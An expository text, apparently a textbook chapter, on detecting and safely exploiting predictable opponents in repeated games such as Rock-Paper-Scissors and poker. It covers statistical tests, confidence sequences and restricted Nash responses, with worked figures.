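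The agent's own moves matter because the opponent may be reacting to them. Blum and Dutz (2024), in *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, study an opponent that always plays whatever beats the other player's last action. If the other player throws at random in Rock-Paper-Scissors, this opponent's throws look random in a record of its moves alone, but with both players' moves in the record, each one can be predicted from the other player's previous throw. An agent can try each throw once, note the replies, and win every round from the fifth onwards.

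*Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2008) presents a learner for opponents whose play depends only on the last $k$ rounds. Each possible history of $k$ rounds fixes the probabilities of such an opponent's next action, so the learner can plan as if it were alone in an uncertain environment. It assumes that any history it hasn't seen offers the best possible payoff, which leads it to try new ones.

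They tested it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get 3 if they cooperate and only 2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. One opponent kept cooperating as long as the learner had cooperated at least once in the last three rounds. Within about ten rounds, the learner had found that it could keep defecting twice and then cooperating once. A frequency count would have shown only that the opponent usually cooperates.

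Predicting from longer histories takes far more data. Rock-Paper-Scissors has 9 possible outcomes a round, so there are 81 histories of two rounds and 729 of three. In a 1,000-round match, the agent would see each two-round history about 12 times on average, and each three-round history once or twice. That may be enough for an opponent that never randomises, since seeing a history once reveals its reply, but it is far too little to measure a slight preference.

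If the designer can list the likely opponents, the agent can learn faster by keeping a probability for each type on the list. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two types by how much more likely one was than the other to produce the latest throw. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to be uniform or the 60% scissors player from earlier. Each scissors multiplies the odds in favour of the scissors player by 0.6 ÷ 1/3 = 1.8, and any other throw multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 1/3 = 0.6. After 20 rounds with 12 scissors, the odds are

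$$1.8^{12} \times 0.6^{8} \approx 19 \text{ to } 1.$$

For opponents that don't randomise, Blum and Dutz use a simpler rule. The agent predicts the action that most of the remaining types would take, then deletes every type that would have acted differently from the opponent. Each mistaken prediction removes at least half of the list, so a list of 1,024 types allows at most 10 mistakes. The method works even if the agent doesn't know the payoffs, because it can also list every possible payoff matrix.

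But correct predictions don't always lead to wins in that case. In one of their examples, two payoff matrices fit the opponent's behaviour equally well. An agent that uses the wrong one predicts every move correctly but loses two rounds out of three and ties the rest.

A list of types can also make the agent confidently wrong if the real opponent isn't on it. If the list has only the uniform and mostly-scissors types, then after 30 rounds against the rotating player the agent will put the odds that it is uniform at about 77 to 1, and more data will increase them. The designer can add a broad type that allows any move frequencies after each recent history, and check whether the favoured type predicts better than chance.

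Neural networks can learn from examples which parts of a history matter. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict opponents in Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck. The transformer's inputs include how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in several situations. In the first phase of training, the agent plays an equilibrium strategy but makes a random move 15% of the time, so that the training data also includes opponents' responses to unusual play.

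The test opponents played equilibrium strategies biased towards one of six styles, each in a mild and a strong version. Against the most extreme opponent, which raised far too often, the agent earned 0.82 big blinds (poker's standard unit of betting) more per hand than equilibrium play. Its average gain against the other eleven was only 0.04, and it did worse than equilibrium play against four of the six mild versions. These results don't separate errors in predicting the opponent from errors in responding to it, but they are consistent with the sample-size calculations below, in which extreme opponents are much quicker to identify.

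Language models can also write prediction strategies or make predictions themselves, though early results were poor. When prompted for a strategy to guess an opponent's next move, GPT-4.5 and Mistral-Small both produced one that predicts the opponent's most frequent move. This worked against a constant opponent but failed against more complex patterns. GPT-4.5 dates from early 2025, so current models may well do better.

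### How many rounds it takes

Even a uniformly random player will throw scissors more than a third of the time in some matches. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far luck can move a frequency. If a player throws scissors with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent rounds, and $\hat p$ is the observed share, then

$$P\left(|\hat p - p| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right side to 5% gives a band of $t = \sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$, or about $1.36/\sqrt{n}$, on either side of the observed share. The agent can rule out uniform play once one third lies outside the band. If the observed share differs from one third by $g$, this takes about $1.84/g^2$ rounds, so a gap half as large takes four times as many rounds.

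| True scissors rate | Rounds until the band excludes one third, if the observed share matches the true rate | Rounds to detect it at least 95% of the time | Average gain from throwing rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 26 | 104 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 67 | 266 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 415 | 1,660 | 0.10 |
| 38% | 847 | 3,388 | 0.07 |

The last column assumes that the player splits the remaining throws evenly between rock and paper. The two columns of rounds differ because the observed share falls below the true rate about half the time, so at 26 rounds the agent would miss a 60% scissors player in roughly half of all matches. To be 95% sure of detecting such a player, the agent needs a band half as wide, which takes four times as many rounds.

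An agent needs only 5 rounds to detect a player who always chooses scissors. In a 1,000-round match, an agent that waits 26 rounds before exploiting a player who chooses one move 60% of the time can still win about 390 points. If the player chooses that move only 38% of the time, the agent needs 847 rounds to be sure of the bias and can then win only about 11 points. Mild biases are slow to detect and yield few points, so an agent in a short match loses little by ignoring them.

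Hoeffding's inequality works for any probability, so a test designed for this game would need somewhat fewer rounds. But the figures assume that the agent decided in advance to look only at scissors. If it looks for a bias towards any of the three throws, it has three chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% among them raises the 26 rounds to 34 and the 847 to about 1,100.

### Testing the order of the throws

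All these calculations assume that the rounds are independent, which is exactly what the rotating player violates. Ganzfried (2023), in *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, therefore tests the frequencies and the order separately:

1. A chi-squared test compares how often each throw occurred with how often the target strategy would produce it. If throw $j$ occurred $n_j$ times and has target probability $p_j$, the test adds up $(n_j - np_j)^2/(np_j)$ over the throws. A large total means that the frequencies don't fit.
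2. A runs test counts unbroken stretches of the same throw. The sequence rock, rock, paper, scissors has three runs. A random ordering of the same throws would average $\left(n(n+1) - \sum_j n_j^2\right)/n$ runs, and the test checks whether the actual number is suspiciously high or low.
3. Each test gets half of the permitted false-alarm rate, so 2.5% each for a total of 5%. If either test finds a discrepancy, the agent concludes that the opponent isn't playing the target strategy.

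Fifty throws of the rotation contain 17 rocks, 17 papers and 16 scissors, which is as close to uniform as 50 throws can get. The chi-squared total is 0.04, so the frequency test does not detect the pattern. But every throw differs from the one before, so there are 50 runs, while a random ordering would average about 34. A difference that large would occur by chance in about two of every million matches.

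Ganzfried applied the test to 500 people who had each played 50 rounds against a computer. It rejected uniform random play for 195 of them, compared with at most about 25 expected by chance. The runs test detected 178 people and the chi-squared test 27, with 10 detected by both. Most of the 195 departed from random play in the order of their throws, which a simple count of each throw would have missed.

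The data don't support Ganzfried's conclusion that the other 305 people were following the uniform strategy. Fifty rounds are too few to detect a mild bias, so someone who threw scissors 40% of the time would usually pass. A completely predictable player can also pass both tests. If a player endlessly repeats rock, rock, paper, scissors, paper, paper, rock, scissors, scissors, each throw makes up a third of the total, and a third of the throws repeat the previous one, as in random play. The last two throws always determine the next, although the last throw alone gives no clue to it.

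Ganzfried proposes that the agent play the equilibrium strategy for a fixed number of rounds and then run the test once on the opponent. If the opponent passes, the agent keeps playing the equilibrium strategy for the rest of the match. If not, it starts responding to its model of the opponent. This procedure would miss an opponent that always beats the agent's last throw, because uniform play by the agent makes that opponent look uniform too. Including the agent's own moves in the test would fix this.

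Equilibrium is a natural baseline for a player's moves in Rock-Paper-Scissors, because an opponent can gain from any departure from it. In Chicken, always going straight and always swerving are both equilibrium strategies, so we learn little about whether a driver is exploitable by checking whether the driver's moves match an equilibrium. It is more useful to ask which equilibrium, if any, the moves fit.

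### Checking more than once

An opponent can change after the agent has tested it, so a single test isn't enough. But each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Tests after successive rounds share most of their data, so the risk grows more slowly, but an agent that keeps using the ordinary band for a single test will eventually conclude that even a uniformly random player is predictable.

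Statisticians deal with this by using a *confidence sequence*, a series of bands with a 95% chance that every one of them, at every round, contains the true rate. The agent can then check as often as it likes and stop whenever it likes, which is why such methods are called *anytime-valid*. The bands have to be wider than those for a single test. A simple way to build them is to give round $n$ a share $1/(n(n+1))$ of the total 5%. The shares add up to one however long the match lasts, and the band becomes

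$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(40\,n(n+1)\right)}{2n}}.$$

With this band, distinguishing a 60% scissors rate from one third takes 90 rounds instead of 26, and distinguishing a 38% rate takes about 4,700 instead of 850. More refined bands are narrower. The agent can also save rounds by checking less often. If it checks only at rounds 32, 64, 128 and so on, and gives the $k$-th check a share $1/(k(k+1))$ of the allowed error probability, it can identify the 60% player at round 32 and the 38% player at round 2,048.

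A confidence sequence prevents repeated checks from causing extra false alarms, but it still assumes that the opponent's rate stays the same. If an opponent plays uniformly for 1,000 rounds and then switches to always playing rock, its overall share of rock takes about 150 more rounds to leave the band. An agent that expects changes should also test recent rounds alone, or restart its counts periodically, and divide the allowed false-alarm probability among all these tests.

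A learner can skip most of this work when it meets a kind of opponent it has met before. Chakraborty and Stone's learner spent 20 rounds building a rough model of each new opponent, then compared that model with earlier ones it had stored. If a stored model was close enough, the learner merged the two and continued from the merged model for the next 80 rounds. It updated the store only if the opponent still matched the same model at the end.

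### How Iocaine Powder combined its predictors

A prediction method can fail because the opponent knows it. *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice* describes its author's game against a friend. The author had seen a chart showing that people open with rock most often and planned to throw paper, but the friend had seen the same chart and threw scissors.

Iocaine Powder, a program by Dan Egnor, handled this problem well enough to win the first international Rock-Paper-Scissors programming competition in 1999. The ICGA, an association for computer games, lists it as third in the second competition a year later. Boing Boing (2002) quotes a write-up according to which it won all 25 tournaments of the open event. Bozsolik, in *Opponent Modelling in RoShamBo*, explains how it chose each throw:

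1. **Make basic predictions.** One predictor names the opponent's most frequent throw. Another searches the match for earlier stretches that look like the last few rounds and predicts what usually came next, giving more weight to longer matches. A third guesses at random.
2. **Second-guess each prediction.** Suppose a predictor expects rock. The obvious reply is paper. An opponent who foresees this will throw scissors, so the program also considers rock. An opponent who foresees that will throw paper, so it considers scissors. One more step leads back to paper, so there are only three replies to consider.
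3. **Repeat from the opponent's side.** The opponent may be using the same predictor, so the program runs it on its own moves. If it predicts that the program will throw rock, the opponent should throw paper, and the program considers scissors. Two further rounds of second-guessing give paper and rock.
4. **Choose by past results.** Each predictor now has six versions, and two of them recommend each throw. The program works out how each version would have done in earlier rounds and follows the most successful.
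5. **Vary how far back to look.** A version that did well over 1,000 rounds may have done badly over the last 10. The program scores its versions over several periods and uses the period that has led to the best choices so far.

Only the scoring narrows down the choice, since the six versions together recommend every throw equally. The scoring works as long as the opponent changes its way of thinking slowly. If an opponent outwits every version, their scores fall below that of random guessing. The program then plays randomly and stops losing on average.

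More layers of second-guessing add little. The forum thread *Iocaine Powder* (2019) quotes a comment in the code of Phasenbott, a rival bot, whose programmer tried extra layers and found them not worthwhile after the first couple of steps. Iocaine Powder did nothing to disguise its own play, so Bozsolik expects that a bot written specifically to beat it would succeed.

### Opponents that only pretend to be predictable

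An opponent that knows the agent is looking for patterns can set up a false one. Hofstadter (1985), in *Undercut, Flaunt, Pounce, and Mediocrity*, gives an example from a number game where a player gains by naming a number exactly one below the other player's. He could choose 4 several times to tempt his friend Robert into naming 3, then switch to 2. He adds that Robert would be well aware of this trick and have versions of his own.

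In Rock-Paper-Scissors, an opponent can appear predictable without lowering its expected score. While the agent collects data by playing uniformly, every throw earns the opponent an average of 0, so the opponent can throw rock 26 times in a row. Once the agent switches to paper, the opponent switches to scissors. An agent that responds to the overall frequencies would keep throwing paper for 13 rounds and lose them all.

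Looking only at the last ten rounds would cut the losses to four. But the 95% band for ten rounds is 43 percentage points on either side, so the agent would often react to patterns that were due to chance. An opponent can also set subtler traps. Damer and Gini describe a method by de Cote and Jennings for beating fictitious play, the learner that assumes past frequencies will continue. The method uses sequences of moves that fictitious play treats as a fixed mixture but that earn more than the mixture would.

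The clearest sign of a trap is that the agent's forecasts are accurate until it starts acting on them. The agent should therefore keep separate records for rounds played with its default strategy and rounds played on a forecast, and compare its average payoff in the forecast rounds with the payoff its model predicted. If the model predicted 0.4 a round and the agent is averaging 0, confirming the shortfall with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 47 rounds. A reversal like the one from rock to scissors is noticeable within a few rounds.

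An opponent that is only learning from its losses would leave much the same record, but the agent can return to its default strategy without knowing the opponent's motive. The agent can also make traps harder to time by starting to exploit at a random round instead of right after a test result. Limiting how much it stakes on a forecast, which the next section covers, reduces the damage when these checks fail.

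### Probes that do lasting harm

Watching an opponent isn't always enough to predict it, because some opponents differ only in how they would respond to something the agent hasn't done. Chakraborty and Stone give the example of two opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, one that always cooperates and another, known as *grim trigger*, that cooperates until the agent defects and then defects forever. As long as the agent cooperates, both opponents cooperate too, so it can't tell them apart however many rounds it plays.

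A single defection shows which of the two opponents the agent faces, but if it is grim trigger, the agent can never get back to mutual cooperation. Chakraborty and Stone conclude that no learner can play optimally against both opponents unless it can restart the game. Their own learner is guaranteed to find the best response only if every history stays reachable. Against grim trigger, it would end up playing the best response to whatever it had learned by the time cooperation ended.

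The value of the probe depends on how likely each opponent is. Suppose $T$ rounds remain. If the opponent always cooperates, the agent can defect from now on and earn 4 a round instead of 3, a total gain of $T$. If the opponent plays grim trigger, the agent gains 1 in the first round and loses 1 in each of the others, a total loss of $T-2$. With 100 rounds left, the probe increases the agent's average total payoff only if the chance that the opponent plays grim trigger is below about 50.5%. The agent has to estimate that chance from other matches, because this one contains no evidence about it.

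After a probe, permanent retaliation looks at first like temporary retaliation. Another of Chakraborty and Stone's opponents punished any defection in the last three rounds, so it cooperated again after three rounds of cooperation, whereas grim trigger never does. The agent can tell the two opponents apart only by cooperating for a while after the probe and accepting a payoff of 1 in each round that the opponent still punishes.

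Probing is safest when its consequences end quickly. An auctioneer who sells to bidders from the same pool every day starts afresh with each sale, and can try something new in one sale and use the result in the next. Designers can also probe a copy of the opponent in simulation, or search old records for matches in which someone else defected. If none of these is possible, the agent should favour probes that it can undo.

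In Chicken, the agent may need a probe to find out whether an opponent is committed to going straight. If the agent has always swerved, a driver who will never swerve and a driver who is best-responding both go straight every time. The agent has to go straight itself to tell them apart, and in each crash it gives up the payoff of 1 it would have earned by swerving. One crash may not be enough, because a driver who best-responds to the agent's average past play swerves only when the agent has gone straight more than half the time. After 20 rounds of swerving, the agent would have to crash more than 20 times before that driver swerved.

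## Profiting from a predictable opponent in zero-sum games

An agent with a model of its opponent has to decide how far to trust that model. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy needs no model and guarantees the value of the game, but it may win no more than that against a weak opponent. A best response to the model earns the most if the model is right but can lose heavily if it is wrong. *Safe exploitation* means playing a strategy between these two, to profit from the opponent's errors while limiting losses from errors in the model.

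### What each unit of risk buys

Against the 60% scissors player from earlier, rock earns an average of 0.4 a round, scissors earns 0 and paper loses 0.4. If the agent throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $x_R$, $x_P$ and $x_S$, its average gain is

$$0.4\,(x_R - x_P).$$

The player may not behave as the model predicts. An opponent who knew the agent's probabilities would earn $x_S - x_P$ by throwing rock, $x_R - x_S$ by throwing paper and $x_P - x_R$ by throwing scissors. The agent's exploitability is the largest of these three numbers.

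| Strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Pure rock in a third of rounds, uniform in the rest | 5/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 0.133 | 1/3 |
| Rock and scissors only | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.267 | 1/3 |
| Pure rock | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

The two middle strategies carry the same risk, but one gains twice as much. Mixing rock with uniform play gains less because the agent still throws paper in 2/9 of rounds, and paper loses to this player. Mixing rock with scissors works better because scissors breaks even against this player and beats the paper that a hostile opponent would throw against rock.

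To find the best strategy for every level of risk, let $\varepsilon$ be the most exploitability the agent will accept. Then

$$x_R - x_P = (x_R - x_S) + (x_S - x_P) \le 2\varepsilon,$$

so the gain can't exceed $0.8\varepsilon$. The agent reaches this limit by keeping scissors at 1/3 and moving a probability of $\varepsilon$ from paper to rock. At $\varepsilon = 1/3$ it runs out of paper. From there it can only replace scissors with rock, which gives $x_R = (1+\varepsilon)/2$. The whole frontier is therefore

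$$g(\varepsilon) = \begin{cases} 0.8\,\varepsilon & \text{if } 0 \le \varepsilon \le 1/3, \\ 0.2 + 0.2\,\varepsilon & \text{if } 1/3 \le \varepsilon \le 1. \end{cases}$$

Moving from the rock-and-scissors mixture to pure rock triples the agent's exploitability but raises its gain by only 50%, so each added unit of exploitability yields a quarter as much gain as it did up to the mixture. The mixture also loses less from ordinary prediction errors. If the player has switched to 60% paper, pure rock loses an average of 0.4 per round, while the mixture loses 0.133.

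### Restricted Nash responses

*Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) introduced the term *ε-safe* for strategies that can lose at most ε relative to a safe value, which in a zero-sum game is the value of the game. The frontier above consists of the best ε-safe responses to the mostly-scissors player. Finding such responses directly is easy in Rock-Paper-Scissors, but *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) reported that it was impractical in even moderately large games and proposed another way to find them.

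An agent may have a model of a poker program whose designer has since released a new version. The new version might play 75% of hands exactly as before and the other 25% in some unknown way. This situation can be treated as a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability $p$ and is otherwise free to play whatever is worst for the agent. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a *restricted Nash response*. At $p = 0$ it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at $p = 1$ it is a best response to the model. Any program that can solve the original game can also solve the modified one, which adds a random event at the start, hidden from the agent, that decides whether the opponent is free.

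Against the mostly-scissors player, the agent chooses its exploitability to maximise

$$p\,g(\varepsilon) - (1-p)\,\varepsilon.$$

On the first part of the frontier, extra risk pays if $0.8p > 1-p$, which means $p > 0.556$. On the second part it pays if $0.2p > 1-p$, which means $p > 0.833$. The restricted Nash response therefore jumps:

- Below $p = 0.556$, the agent plays uniformly and gains nothing.
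- Between 0.556 and 0.833, it plays rock 2/3 of the time and scissors 1/3.
- Above 0.833, it always plays rock.

When $p$ is exactly 0.556 or 0.833, all strategies along a stretch of the frontier are equally good. A designer who tries only $p = 0.5$ and $p = 0.7$ would see exploitability jump from 0 to 1/3. To keep exploitability at 0.2, the agent can play the rock-and-scissors mixture in 60% of rounds and uniformly in the rest, which gains 0.16. This works because it mixes two neighbouring corners of the frontier, whereas mixing pure rock with uniform play skips the corner between them.

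The number $p$ can also represent how much the agent trusts its model, if the agent assumes the worst whenever the model is wrong. On that assumption, pure rock does better than uniform play once the model is right more than 71% of the time, but the rock-and-scissors mixture does better than both until that figure reaches 83%.

Johanson and colleagues proved that, for any $p$ above 0, no strategy earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response without also being more exploitable. They worked on two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about $9 \times 10^{17}$ game states. They made the calculations feasible by grouping similar hands, which reduced the game to about 6.5 billion states.

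Experiments with seven poker programs show why a full best response is dangerous. Researchers computed an approximate best response to each program and played it against all seven. Results are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750. The response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 from it but lost to the other six, including a loss of 701 to one called A80. An approximate equilibrium strategy beat all seven but won only 93 from A60.

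When Johanson and colleagues varied $p$, they found a frontier shaped much like the one for Rock-Paper-Scissors. The agent could be far less exploitable than a best response while giving up only a small part of its winnings against the model.

### When the model has gaps

These frontiers assume that the model is correct. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, built a model from observed hands instead and tested restricted Nash responses against the real opponent, an overly aggressive poker program. They found three problems:

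- **Overfitting.** Raising $p$ always increased winnings against the model, but beyond some point it reduced winnings against the real program.
- **Too little data.** With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising $p$ made the agent both more exploitable and less profitable.
- **The wrong data.** A model built from a million hands of the program playing itself was useless. The program avoided many situations in those hands, and in unobserved situations the model simply assumed that it would call. Hands against a player who never folds, and who calls or raises at random, worked better because they forced the program into many more situations.

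A restricted Nash response applies one value of $p$ to the entire model, including the parts that are guesses. Johanson and Bowling's alternative, the *data-biased response*, sets a separate probability for each situation the opponent can recognise, depending on how much confidence the data justify. Suppose the agent has seen an opponent open the betting 5,000 times but has never seen it face a second raise. The modified game can then make the opponent follow the model with high probability when it opens, and leave it completely free when it faces a second raise, so that the agent plays cautiously there.

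Johanson and Bowling report that data-biased responses perform well even with very limited data. In a single round of Rock-Paper-Scissors, data-biased responses are the same as restricted Nash responses, because the player faces only one situation.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

An agent that plays a restricted or data-biased response risks doing worse than equilibrium. A stricter standard requires the agent to average at least the value of the game over the whole match, whatever the opponent does. Ganzfried and Sandholm showed in 2015 that an agent can sometimes meet this standard and still exploit an opponent, disproving their own earlier conjecture (Jeary and Turrini, 2023, *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*).

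Their solution relies on *gifts*. An opponent gives a gift when it plays a strategy that isn't a best response to one of the agent's equilibrium strategies. The agent can then earn more than the value of the game without taking any risk, and it can stake the surplus later. One version works like this:

1. The agent starts with a budget of 0 and plays an equilibrium strategy.
2. After each round, it calculates what its strategy would earn on average against the action the opponent took. It adds any surplus over the value of the game to the budget and subtracts any shortfall.
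3. Before each round, it computes a best response to its model. If the exploitability of that response is no greater than the budget, the agent plays it. Otherwise it plays the equilibrium strategy.

For example, add a throw called "dud" to Rock-Paper-Scissors that loses 1 point to each of the other throws. Playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is still an equilibrium strategy. If the opponent throws dud once, the agent's budget rises to 1, which is enough for one round of pure rock. In that round, the budget falls back to 0 if the opponent throws paper and grows to 2 if the opponent throws scissors.

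In poker, the agent also doesn't know what the opponent would have done with other cards. In the version that Jeary and Turrini adapt, the agent sees the opponent's cards after each hand. It then assumes that the opponent would have played any other cards in the way that hurt the agent most, so it never overestimates how much the opponent gave away.

In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, an opponent can't give a gift, because uniform play averages 0 against every throw. The agent's budget for taking risks therefore never grows, and a strictly safe agent has to keep playing uniformly, even against someone who has thrown rock a thousand times in a row.

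The agent also can't safely risk points it won by luck. Suppose it plays rock-paper-scissors uniformly at random, except that it throws rock in the second round whenever it wins the first. An opponent who expects this throws paper and wins the point back. The agent wins the first round a third of the time, so this plan loses an average of 1/3 of a point against this opponent.

The same problem arises in every symmetric zero-sum game whose equilibrium strategy uses all the actions. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) note in *Best of Both Worlds* that such a strategy never wins money from anyone. In these games, the equilibrium is perfectly safe, but an agent that insists on perfect safety can never profit from a weak opponent.

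Ganzfried and Sandholm's method needs an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for large forms of poker. Jeary and Turrini therefore measured gifts against the worst-case payoff of the agent's approximate strategy instead of the value of the game.

Suppose an agent's default in Rock-Paper-Scissors is 34% rock, 33% paper and 33% scissors. Its worst-case payoff is −0.01 a round, when the opponent plays paper. Relative to that baseline, it gains 0.02 when the opponent plays scissors and 0.01 when the opponent plays rock. The mostly-scissors player therefore adds an average of 0.014 a round to the budget. After about 71 rounds, the budget is large enough for the agent to play its first round of pure rock. The agent's only sacrifice is that its guaranteed payoff drops from 0 to −0.01 a round.

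### Accepting a small total loss

A loss of 0.01 a round still adds up to 100 points over 10,000 rounds. McCracken and Bowling had already found a way to slow the growth of the total loss. Their agent receives a new, smaller allowance each round, for instance $\beta/t$ in round $t$. Over $T$ rounds these allowances add up to roughly $\beta \ln T$, so the average loss per round approaches zero. Jeary and Turrini object that the proof of safety assumes an endless match, so it doesn't cover real ones.

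Müller and colleagues showed that an agent can limit its total loss to a constant, however long the match, and still win an amount proportional to the number of rounds from a weak opponent. This holds even if the agent sees only its own result each round and not what its other actions would have earned.

Their method builds on an older algorithm, Phased Aggression, and combines an equilibrium strategy with a learner. The learner shifts probability towards actions that have done well. Let $A$ be the number of actions, $T$ the number of rounds and $\delta$ the smallest probability that the equilibrium gives to any action. With costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm sets

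$$R = \frac{1}{\delta}\sqrt{2T\ln A}$$

and proceeds as follows:

1. **Mix.** In each round, the agent follows the learner with probability $\alpha$ and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. At first $\alpha = 1/R$, which is very small.
2. **Estimate.** The agent divides the cost it observed by the probability of the action it took, and records 0 for the other actions. If it threw rock with probability 1/3 and paid a cost of 1, the estimate for rock is 3. These estimates are very noisy but correct on average.
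3. **Learn.** The learner updates its probabilities using the estimates.
4. **Compare.** If the equilibrium strategy has done worse than some other strategy by more than $2R$ since the phase began, the agent doubles $\alpha$, restarts the learner and begins a new phase.
5. **Let go.** Once $\alpha$ reaches 1, the agent follows the learner alone.

The doubling keeps the total loss small. In each phase before the last step, the learner alone can fall behind the equilibrium strategy by at most $R$. In phase $k$ the agent follows the learner with probability $2^{k-1}/R$, so the agent falls behind by at most $2^{k-1}$. A phase ends only if the agent has gained at least $2^{k-1}$ on the equilibrium strategy. An agent in phase 4 has therefore gained at least $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ in earlier phases and can lose at most 8 in this one. The agent ends at most 1 behind on average, however many phases there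 are.

This resembles risking only what the opponent has given away, except that the agent starts with a loan of 1. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, where payoffs run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, the loan is worth 2 points. The approach limits the average loss but not the effect of luck. Even a player who chooses moves uniformly at random has a score with a standard deviation of about 26 points over 1,000 rounds.

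The other guarantee is that the agent's *regret*, which is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout, grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}/\delta$, apart from logarithmic factors. The amount that can be won from a weak opponent with a fixed strategy is proportional to $T$, so in a long enough match the agent wins nearly all of it. Müller and colleagues also proved that no algorithm with a constant loss can do better than about $\sqrt{T/\delta}$ in general, so there is limited room for improvement.

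The equilibrium strategy must use every action, or $\delta$ is zero and the bound is meaningless. An agent whose safe strategy always takes the same action would learn nothing about the alternatives, and it would have to risk more than a constant amount to learn about them. If the equilibrium omits some actions, the agent can run the algorithm on the rest, but it then misses any profit that requires the omitted actions.

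The guarantee on winnings also assumes that the opponent doesn't react to the agent. An opponent that notices it is losing could switch to equilibrium play and leave the agent nothing to win. How much an agent can guarantee against adaptive opponents in zero-sum games is still open.

With the constants from the proof, the algorithm is also very slow. In a 1,000-round match of Rock-Paper-Scissors, $R$ is about 141, so a phase ends only when uniform play has fallen behind by about 281. Against the mostly-scissors player, uniform play falls behind by 0.2 a round on this scale, so the first phase would last about 1,400 rounds on average. By the end of the match, the agent would typically still be following the learner less than 1% of the time. It would win at most about 3 points, compared with 267 for the fixed mixture of rock and scissors.

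In experiments with Kuhn poker, a three-card game, Müller and colleagues' algorithm exploited opponents within 1,000 rounds. One opponent played the equilibrium strategy except that it always bluffed with the lowest card. Against this opponent, the equilibrium strategy won nothing, and a standard learning algorithm lost money before it started winning. Müller and colleagues' algorithm stayed level with the equilibrium strategy at first and then won at nearly the best possible rate. When the three methods played each other, only the standard learning algorithm lost money.

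### Certifying each strategy before playing it

All these methods derive their guarantees from how the agent builds its strategy. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (July 2026) instead build a strategy by whatever means seem profitable and then, before the agent plays it, measure how much it could lose. They tested their method, confidence-scheduled restricted Nash responses (CS-RNR), mainly in 800-hand matches of Leduc Hold'em, a six-card poker game.

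Leduc poker has 288 situations in which a player may have to act, too many to study separately in 800 hands. To detect departures from equilibrium play, the agent therefore sorts the opponent's situations into 12 pools, such as "holds a pair and faces a raise". For each pool, it compares how often the opponent folds, calls or raises with how often an equilibrium player would. It uses confidence sequences, which remain valid when checked repeatedly, and flags an action only if the entire confidence interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. The chance of any false flag during a match is at most 5%, under some simplifying assumptions about the pools.

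The agent models its opponent by starting from the equilibrium strategy and changing only the flagged frequencies, by the smallest amount that fits the data. If an equilibrium player would fold 20% of the time and the interval for the opponent's folding frequency runs from 45% to 65%, the modelled opponent folds 45% of the time, because that is the end of the interval nearest to equilibrium.

In the restricted solve, the agent computes a response to this model, with the opponent required to follow the model with probability $p$ at every decision. The probability $p$ can be 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

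The agent then runs a full-tree check. It returns to the original game, where the opponent's choices are unrestricted, and searches every branch for the opponent's best reply to the proposed strategy. The opponent's payoff from that reply, minus its equilibrium payoff, is the strategy's *certificate*, which equals the strategy's exploitability up to a small numerical error.

The agent plays the strategy only if its certificate is within the user's budget, which was 0.15 chips a hand in the main tests. It repeats the process after hands 40, 80, 160, 320, 480 and 640. Each time, it checks the current $p$ against the updated model, lowers $p$ if the certificate is over budget, and otherwise tries up to two higher values. If it has flagged nothing, it plays the equilibrium strategy.

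The check doesn't use the opponent model, so a bad model can make the agent miss profits but can't push its average loss above the budget. This holds even if the opponent knows the agent's strategy and changes its own every hand.

### What the certificates achieved

Li and Huang used 24 scripted opponents. Twelve played the equilibrium strategy except for one or two glaring blunders, such as folding the best possible hand. The other twelve deviated slightly in every situation. The table gives the agent's average gain over equilibrium play, in chips per hand, during the last fifth of the match, and the highest exploitability of any strategy it used.

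| Method | Gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0 | 0 |
| Yes-or-no gate | 0.034 | not certified |
| Best response to the model in half of hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with $p$ fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The gate tries a possible exploit in a tenth of hands and switches to a full best response only when its winnings prove that the exploit works. CS-RNR gained 6.2 times as much, but the gate is a weak baseline because it lost money to three opponents on trials that never established whether the exploit worked. A restricted response with a fixed $p$ came within 8% of CS-RNR's gain and kept exploitability under the 0.15 limit, although nothing in that method enforced it. In a smaller test with $p$ fixed at 0.7, exploitability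 rose to 0.248. Most of the profit therefore comes from the restricted response, and the certificate mainly saves the designer from guessing a safe $p$.

The simple mixture gained slightly more than CS-RNR but was nearly 14 times as exploitable. It has the same flaw as diluted rock, because a best response to a model close to equilibrium can still be an extreme strategy, and playing it half the time leaves the player with half its exploitability. In Leduc, the best response to the mildest opponent could be exploited for 3.01 chips a hand.

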